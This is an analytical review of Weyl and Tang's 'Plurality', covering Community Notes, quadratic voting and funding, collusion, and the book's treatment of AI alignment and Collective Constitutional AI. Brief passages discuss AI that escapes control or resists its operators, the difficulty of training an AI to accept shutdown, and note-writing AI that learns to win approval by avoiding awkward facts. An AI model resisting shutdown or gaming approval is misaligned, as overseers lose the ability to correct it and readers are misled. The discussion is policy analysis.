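Suppose that 90 people on the left and ten on the right rate two notes. Everyone on the left likes the first note and nobody on the right does, so it has 90% approval. The second note has 80% approval on each side. If the left is at −1 and the right at +1, and we ignore leniency and the penalties, the first note's ratings fit a shared score (μ + iₙ) of 0.5, with a viewpoint effect that adds 0.5 on the left and subtracts 0.5 on the right. The second note's ratings fit a shared score of 0.8 with no viewpoint effect, so the second note scores higher.

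Weyl and Tang call iₙ "objective quality" and put the term in quotation marks themselves. They are right to be careful, because iₙ measures appeal across viewpoints, and a false note that both sides liked would score well. The 2022 algorithm also ignored raters who had agreed with its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This and other filters removed about half of all raters. Such a rule keeps out vandals but may also exclude people who dissent for good reasons.

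Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority. But the team used this survey to select its algorithm, so chance may have inflated the 41% figure. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, which is the fairer estimate. In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

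Later research also found that notes slow the spread of misleading posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced spread by 62% on average. It also cites a review of notes about Covid-19 vaccines that judged 97% of them entirely accurate. That result is reassuring, but it covers one topic with good sources and doesn't show that bridging selects true notes on every topic.

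Writing notes takes volunteers time, and most notes never get enough support to appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De, Revel and colleagues, 2025) proposed that language models should write notes too, while only humans rate them. X allowed the first AI writer in September 2025. A year later, the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86%. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, built an AI writer that produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes.

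An independent test had more mixed results. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre and on the left scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher than the human ones, but raters on the right scored them only about one point higher. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this gap partly to timing, since AI notes usually arrived later, collected fewer ratings and so got lower scores. Ratings also measure approval, and Miller's team trained its writer on what raters had found helpful, so an AI that learns to win approval from both sides may also learn to avoid awkward facts.

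### Quadratic voting

*Plurality*'s chapter *⿻ Voting* (5-6) covers decisions that a group has to make without agreement. It begins with an argument by the statistician Lionel Penrose. If 10,000 people vote yes or no independently and at random, most of their votes cancel out, and the typical gap between the sides is about √10,000, or 100 votes. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together can match that gap. Weyl and Tang conclude that a participant's voting weight should grow with the square root of its stake, a form of degressive proportionality. A country with four times the population of another would get twice the votes.

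Penrose's argument holds only if voters are evenly divided as well as independent. If each of the 10,000 has a 55% chance of voting yes, the expected gap between yes and no is 1,000 votes, and the bloc of 100 hardly matters.

Quadratic voting, which the Plural Management protocol also uses, gives each voter a fixed budget of credits. In its basic form, casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits, so the fourth vote takes seven credits and the tenth takes 19. A sensible voter stops when the next vote is no longer worth the credits. Because the credits needed for another vote rise roughly in proportion to the votes already cast, someone who cares twice as much about an issue casts about twice as many votes on it. A voter with 100 credits might cast eight votes on one issue and six on another. If every vote took one credit, she would usually do best to spend all 100 on a single issue.

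Weyl and Tang report that Colorado's state legislature frequently uses quadratic voting to prioritise spending. In Taiwan, the public uses it to help choose the top 20 teams in the Presidential Hackathon, an annual contest for improving public services. A legislature suits the method because members can't vote under fake identities, though they can still trade favours. Repeated use suggests that people find quadratic voting practical, but showing that it leads to better decisions would require comparing its rankings with those that ordinary votes produce.

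Under the square-root rule, online voters can gain votes by creating fake accounts. A person who spends 100 credits on an issue from one account gets ten votes. If she splits the credits evenly among 100 fake accounts, each gets one vote, so she gets 100.

### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding uses similar arithmetic to match small gifts with money from a government or charity. Under the formula in RadicalxChange's *Plural Funding*, if n people give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

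F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the matching fund pays the difference between F and the gifts. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, it receives $100 and no match.

The formula uses a square to address an old problem with public goods. Most of the benefit of a gift to free software, for example, goes to other people, so people give too little. Under the formula, one more dollar from contributor i raises the funding F by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars. A selfish contributor keeps giving until her last dollar brings her one dollar of benefit. At that point, an extra dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) to her. These fractions add up to one across all contributors, so the last dollar of funding brings the group as a whole one dollar of benefit, which is economists' condition for the right amount of a public good.

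The proof assumes that contributors act independently and that the matching fund never runs out. In practice, organisers have to scale the matches down to fit the money available. In February 2024, the book's own page on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, showed $332.84 from 87 contributors. If they all gave the same amount, the full formula would have given the project about $29,000. Weyl and Tang say that platforms of this kind have distributed more than $100 million in total.

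### Collusion and the attempts to stop it

Suppose two people each give $1,000 to a sham project they own. Under the formula, the project receives $4,000, so they make a profit of $2,000, and larger gifts bring larger profits. Buterin, who invented the rule with Weyl and the economist Zoë Hitzig, accepts that two colluders could in principle extract an unlimited amount.

Weyl and Tang's answer is correlation discounting, which gives less weight to support from closely connected people. In a simple version, N people who act as one get √N votes between them. The 100 fake accounts would then get ten votes, the same number their owner could have bought honestly. A more ambitious version, eigenvoting, would search for the independent factors behind people's votes and treat those factors as the voters.

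Gitcoin has tried a version of this idea. According to *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, it used plain quadratic funding from 2018 to 2023, then switched to a "connection-oriented" rule because of drawbacks in practice. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) reports that the new rule had distributed just over $4 million and that Gitcoin had used it in 89% of its grant-awarding ventures. The rule's designers wrote both papers. The figures show that a community with money at stake accepted the change, but they don't measure how much collusion it prevented.

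An algorithm needs data to learn who is connected, and people can tamper with that data. Buterin expects that if it used social media posts, users would write posts or run bots to look independent, so he prefers to use the votes themselves. Multiplying out the quadratic formula shows that the match is a sum over pairs of contributors, in which each pair adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ), where cᵢ and cⱼ are their contributions. In Buterin's pairwise method, each pair has a limited budget and divides it among the projects that both people support, so two people who support all the same projects have less for each one.

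Buterin applies the same idea to an election with five voters. Alice, Bob and Charlie vote yes on issue C, while David and Eve vote no. Each pair of voters has one vote to divide among the issues on which it agrees. David and Eve agree only on C, so their whole vote goes there. Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, so their three pairs have a combined 11/12 of a vote for C (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4, if the pairs agree on three, three and four issues). The no side therefore wins, despite having fewer voters.

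The method limits fraud but does not eliminate it. Ten accounts form 45 pairs and 100 accounts form 4,950, so the amount an attacker can take grows with the square of the number of accounts. Buterin would like it to grow only in proportion to that number, and calls finding such a mechanism an open problem. He also assumes that one owner's accounts would vote alike on everything and therefore lose weight. This holds if the owner cares about every issue, but an owner who cares only about C could make the accounts disagree or abstain on the rest. Each pair would then put its whole vote on C, as David and Eve did.

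Discounting is also hard to defend as fair, even if nobody cheats. Buterin describes people who have the same sources and beliefs as a mass that "might as well just be one person". But members of a trade union may vote alike because a law affects them all the same way, and discounting their votes would punish the kind of ties that Weyl and Tang want to strengthen. Weyl and Tang reply that discounting stops the same groups from forming the majority every time. Voters would still have to accept that some votes count for less, based on records of who associates with whom.

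### Who would build and pay for it

Open protocols are public goods, so markets underfund them too. In the *Policy* chapter (7-0), Weyl and Tang propose that governments and charities spend about 1% of GDP on digital infrastructure, or nearly a trillion dollars a year worldwide. Open-source communities and other civil-society groups would build much of it, working in international networks with support from digital ministries. Their model is ARPA, the US defence agency whose computing office, under J. C. R. Licklider, funded the university network that grew into the internet.

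Weyl and Tang suggest six taxes to pay for this. They would tax:

- large concentrations of computing power, storage and data
- scarce digital space, such as advertising slots and web addresses
- the exchange of personal data or attention for "free" services
- digital assets such as cryptocurrencies
- profits from AI models trained on unlicensed data from the commons
- profits of companies that mainly employ gig workers

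Weyl and Tang cite the US petrol tax as a precedent. The trucking industry opposed it until policymakers reserved the money for roads. But truckers could see the roads, and the governments that collected the tax also built them. A digital tax would require many governments to give money to networks that none of them controls. Weyl and Tang estimate that open-source communities have probably received less than $2 billion in their history. The tax would give these communities hundreds of times that amount every year, and they would struggle to spend it well.

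A recent successor, *The Plural Stack* (Fauler, von Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2026), has a narrower aim and focuses on Europe. The European Parliament noted in January 2026 that the EU depends on other countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. RadicalxChange's *The ⿻ Plural Stack* explains that governments would shift investment and purchasing away from private platforms and commission open protocols instead. Since governments already buy a great deal of technology, this would be much easier to try than new international taxes.

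### Whether bridging uses up diversity

Weyl and Tang give several examples of how bridging differences can reduce the diversity it depends on. Global trade has made people's diets more varied while arguably making their cultures more alike. Couples can grow so similar that they lose what first attracted them to each other, and political consensus can make party competition less vigorous.

But contact also creates new differences. Psychology and economics together produced behavioural economics, and children diverge from their parents. Weyl and Tang hope their tools can encourage such differences. Polis may reveal an unnoticed opinion group, whose members can then organise. A new consensus also gives its opponents a reason to unite, perhaps across old party lines. Correlation discounting might also help, because politicians would gain more from winning over unfamiliar supporters than from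 mobilising their usual ones.

Weyl and Tang admit that none of this is inevitable, and the existing tools do little to bring it about. Polis and Community Notes both rank statements by agreement, and neither gives a higher score when a new point of view appears. Community Notes also places everyone on a single line, so it cannot represent a disagreement that cuts across left and right. Weyl and Tang suggest mapping many communities instead. They would also need a way to measure whether diversity was growing or shrinking. Chapter 5-0 lists 14 kinds of diversity, from religion and profession to species.

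## What the book says about AI and alignment

*Plurality* has no chapter on AI, so this section draws on remarks in several chapters. Weyl and Tang treat AI mainly as one direction in which societies can invest, and think democracies have invested too much in it. They still want to use it, because large language models could help very many people understand one another. They want AI to support human judgement rather than replace it.

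### Intelligence augmentation and Licklider

Plurality's *A Widening Gulf* (chapter 2-0) argues that AI favors whoever already controls the most data and capital, because models improve with more of both. Other societies then feel pressure to allow the same concentration. Copyright, privacy and discrimination law have not kept up, which leaves important choices to small groups of engineers from similar backgrounds. An authoritarian government can also seize a few large companies more easily than many small ones. Weyl and Tang also object to the replacement of workers, which they blame for stagnant growth.

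Weyl and Tang prefer "intelligence augmentation", or IA, which means building machines that make people better at their own work. Their model is J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran ARPA's computing office. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he described logging his working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He proposed giving such chores to a computer that could respond at the speed of conversation, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. At ARPA he funded shared computers at five universities and Douglas Engelbart's Augmentation Research Center, which invented the mouse.

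Plurality's *The Lost Dao* (chapter 3-3) presents this programme as an alternative to AI. Licklider saw it as a stage on the way to AI. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions. One study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking on their own by 1980. He wrote that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though the 15 might be 10 or 500. Weyl and Tang quote this passage without the numbers and start the quotation just after "It seems entirely possible that", so a possibility reads as a prediction. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reads Licklider more faithfully in *Licklider 1960* (2023), taking his argument to be that augmentation may be a passing phase, but one long enough to be worth planning for.

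Weyl and Tang also oversimplify what happened next. They write that the Mansfield Amendments of the early 1970s, which limited ARPA to defence research, helped push its money towards AI and cryptography. But ARPA had funded AI since Licklider's time, including Marvin Minsky's group at MIT, and historians often list the same amendments among the reasons it cut AI research in the mid-1970s. Because ARPA funded both AI and augmentation from one budget, it is hard to show that AI grew at the expense of augmentation.

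### Catastrophic risk

Weyl and Tang take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. Chapter 2-0 describes misaligned AI, along with bioweapons, as a "potentially apocalyptic" danger. They report a growing consensus among technologists that some new technologies, including AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, could pose risks that are hard to prevent once they emerge, and they criticise democracies for failing to plan for this. They list misaligned AI under the antisocial threats rather than the centralizing ones because a divided society will find it harder to act against it.

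Yet a few pages later, Plurality treats the same fear, and the demand for central limits on access, as defining features of Technocracy. It says Technocrats also want developers to build AI "to faithfully execute human desires", which is close to the usual meaning of alignment. Weyl and Tang also put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the centre of the Technocratic view. They define AGI as machines that exceed human capabilities in some general way, leaving little measurable use for human thought. They don't estimate how likely AGI is, or explain what a ⿻ society should do if a company were about to build it.

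This is unfair to people who fear that AI will escape control but don't share Technocracy's politics. They may want an elected legislature to license the largest training runs, much as governments license nuclear reactors. That would be central control, but voters could change it and courts could review it, and its supporters need not want a universal basic income or rule by engineers. Weyl and Tang might support such a law, since they complain that democracies have not planned for the risk. But the book describes the demand for central control only as part of Technocracy, which makes a position that many democrats hold look like a rival camp's programme.

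Weyl and Tang could make a stronger argument against tight control. If governments allow only a few developers to build powerful AI, those developers gain enormous power, and outsiders lose the means to check their work. But with wide access, one careless group among thousands may be enough to cause a disaster. Few people think many independent bioweapons programmes would make the world safer. ⿻ tools could help the public decide what limits it wants, and perhaps help countries agree on them, but they would not stop a developer who ignored those limits.

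### The objection to a single objective

The part of *Plurality* closest to alignment theory is in Chapter 5-0, although it is about society, not AI. Economists often judge a policy by a "social welfare function", a formula that combines everyone's well-being into one score. *Plurality* gives several reasons not to build collaborative technology around such a formula.

One problem is ignorance. People who work with others very different from themselves often change their minds about what is good, so a goal fixed in advance becomes less reliable as the collaboration succeeds. Another is temptation, because designers tend to maximize whatever is simple to describe. Weyl and Tang's example is the economic proof that markets are optimal, which relies on very simple assumptions and has discouraged people from looking for better systems. They also argue that nobody has the universal viewpoint the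 formula assumes. Everyone acts from a particular place and for particular people, so a tool that is good only from a universal viewpoint won't appeal to anyone who could adopt it.

Weyl and Tang want designers to build many tools that serve the goals of different groups, from families to nations, and to expect each tool to fail in some respects. They still think designers need goals, and they blame Google, Facebook and Amazon for bringing features of social life online with no broader public purpose.

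AI developers face a similar problem when they train a system to maximize a score. A video service that trains its algorithm to maximize viewing time will get more of it, whether or not viewers are glad afterwards. Weyl had made a related criticism before the book in *How AI Fails Us* (2021), where he, Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Danielle Allen and others argued that AI research wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous rather than social, and optimizes systems to imitate people instead of helping them.

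Many alignment researchers would accept the point about ignorance and still want an objective. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), proposed machines that treat human preferences as uncertain and keep learning about them from people's behaviour. Such a machine could move beyond its designers' first idea of the good, but it would still need a way to weigh one person's wishes against another's, and the pluralist objection still applies there. But ⿻ tools need a way to do this too. Polis ranks statements by a formula, and the case for quadratic funding depends on showing that it maximizes total benefit. The objection is therefore strongest against relying on any one formula for the final decision.

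### Broad listening and its limits

In *Augmented Deliberation* (chapter 5-4), Weyl and Tang propose using generative foundation models (GFMs) to let one person listen to millions, which is still impossible even though broadcasting lets one person speak to millions. They call this "broad listening", a term they credit to Andrew Trask. People could express themselves in their own words, rather than only through short statements and votes as in Polis, and a model would condense the results for everyone else. Talk to the City, a project of the AI Objectives Institute, already turns a group's statements into an interactive agent that a reader can question about the group's views.

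The main example is Takahiro Anno's campaign for governor of Tokyo in 2024. Anno published a manifesto on GitHub, used Talk to the City to map what voters said, and revised the manifesto in response. Over 15 days, people raised 232 issues and proposed 104 changes, of which the campaign adopted 85. An AI avatar of Anno on YouTube answered about 7,400 questions in 16 days, 77% of those it received. Anno had been little known but won over 150,000 votes (2.3%) and came fifth.

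A small campaign can therefore answer far more questions than a candidate could alone. We can't tell from these numbers whether listening won the votes, since a novel campaign with a talking avatar also attracts publicity. Proposing an edit required some familiarity with GitHub, so the edits came from a much narrower group than the electorate. Still, Anno built on the result and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025 with a new party, Team Mirai.

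A controlled experiment provides better evidence for a more modest use of AI. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle, Christopher Bail and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had them chat online. In some pairs, a language model suggested more understanding ways for one partner to phrase a message before sending it, and that partner could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. The suggestions improved the reported quality of the conversations and made people more willing to respect the other side's right to its views. They did not systematically change people's opinions on policy, which eases the worry about manipulation but also means that politer conversation did not bring the two sides closer to agreeing about guns.

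Weyl and Tang go much further and imagine models that represent people. A model trained on a community's writing might speak for that community, either to help a human representative or to act as a check on one. They describe Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in 2022, whose creators hoped to reach the 15–20% of Danes who don't vote by training a model on texts from more than 200 tiny parties. But nonvoters have not endorsed the tiny parties either, and the Synthetic Party did not get onto the ballot that year. Other models might speak for rivers, forests or future generations by turning scientific measurements into arguments. Measurements can show that a river is warming, but somebody still has to decide what should be done on its behalf.

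Weyl and Tang add that, "for better or worse", such representatives might deliberate faster than most humans could follow and then report back in summaries. This is surprising in a book that warns against handing decisions to machines, though Weyl and Tang see part of the problem. Voters can check how an election turns ballots into a result, but nobody can fully describe how a model turns conversations into a summary, so the losing side has less reason to accept the summary. More capable models will also be harder to audit, and a model that follows instructions blindly may suppress some views. Weyl and Tang therefore expect deliberation to need checks from voting and administration "for a long time to come".

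### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The public can also help decide how the models behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models partly with "Constitutional AI". In this method, a model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a written principle, and thousands of these choices become training data. Anthropic's staff wrote the original principles. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that Siddarth co-founded with Saffron Huang, asked the public to write a set.

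For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in the pilots had submitted off-topic statements. Participants used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275.

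Polis found two opinion groups. The team ranked the statements by Polis's score for common ground and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% agreement in both groups. The team merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

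About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. But the selection rule removed the hardest disagreements. One group favoured the common good over individual rights and the other favoured individual liberty, so neither statement was included. The public constitution therefore gives a chatbot little guidance for answering questions on which those values conflict.

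Anthropic then trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a bias test. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But on opinion polls, the public model's answers matched those of Americans across the political spectrum two to three percentage points less closely, probably because it declined more political questions.

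Anthropic's October 2023 blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reported no significant difference in how helpful or harmless people found the models. In a later paper, Huang and colleagues gave the standard model a 22-point advantage on harmlessness, on a scale like chess ratings, and called it "only just" significant. A model with that advantage wins about 53% of comparisons, so the difference matters little in practice. A larger weakness is that the team had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same prompts, although some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them. Anthropic called this "likely a mistake".

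Weyl and Tang overstate the experiment's influence on Claude 3. They write that Anthropic's Claude 3 "sourced the constitution used to steer model behavior using Polis", and cite the blog post, which appeared five months before Claude 3 and described only the research models. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), most of Claude 3's principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. Anthropic added one principle from the public process, that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Weyl and Tang were also close to the project, since Anthropic's post thanks them and Danielle Allen for support and guidance.

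### What the companies did next

In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave ten teams $100,000 each to test "democratic inputs to AI". One team included members of vTaiwan. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment Team to build on their work. Plurality mentions the grants and the team but was written too early to report results. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, which compared their judgements of chatbot answers with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others.

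Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call this description the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. They list several Claude models among the authors and thank colleagues and external reviewers, but they mention no public vote in the acknowledgements. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with the constitution's values.

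In the 2023 experiment and the 2025 survey, the companies chose the questions and participants and decided which answers to use. vTaiwan had the same weakness, since the government could ignore its results, but Taiwanese voters could at least remove the government. Chatbot users can switch to a competitor, which gives them some influence over how a chatbot responds to them but very little over risks that affect everyone.

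### The authors' later proposals and stronger AI

Tang has since applied the case against single objectives directly to AI. The *6-Pack of Care*, which Tang began with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green in 2025, draws on Joan Tronto's ethics of care. The project proposes judging an AI by how well it looks after particular relationships rather than by a total score for the world. Its model for such an AI is the *kami*, which in Japanese tradition can be the spirit of a single place. A *kami*-like AI would serve one community, keep to a limited role and accept being shut down when the community no longer needed it.

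In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang offers Taiwan's response to AI-generated scam advertisements as an example of the process behind this. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 people and chose 447 volunteers to represent the population. The volunteers discussed the problem online in small groups, with AI helping to run and summarise the discussions. They favoured making platforms liable for such advertisements, and parliament soon passed a law that did so. Weyl and Tang also worked with Luke Thorburn and others on *Prosocial Media* (2025), which proposes feeds that show users which communities a post unites or divides.

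The scam case is a good example of the public setting rules for companies that use AI. It is less useful for understanding how to control an AI that could resist its operators. An AI that accepts being shut down would solve much of the alignment problem, but Tang's proposal mainly describes such an AI and leaves open how to train one reliably. Companies may also prefer one general system that can do every job over thousands of local ones. Governments could require local systems, but they would need the strong control over AI that chapter 2-0 associates with Technocracy.

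Better AI also makes the case for augmentation harder to defend. In 1960 Licklider noted that a program was proving geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students, with similar errors. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and could finish long programming tasks with little help. They now form hypotheses and evaluate results, tasks Licklider had reserved for people. He also expected people to set the goals, but qualified this with "at least in the early years".

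*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better, perhaps because people overruled good advice. Creative tasks showed more promise than decisions, and training or better design might improve the results. But as AI overtakes people at more tasks, Weyl and Tang's case for augmentation can rely less on the claim that collaboration is more productive.

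Weyl and Tang's argument is stronger when applied to politics. A citizen's vote on how to regulate AI counts because the citizen has to live with the outcome, not because the citizen reasons better than a machine. That remains true however capable AI becomes. It justifies keeping people in charge of public decisions, but not keeping them in every job that a machine could do better.
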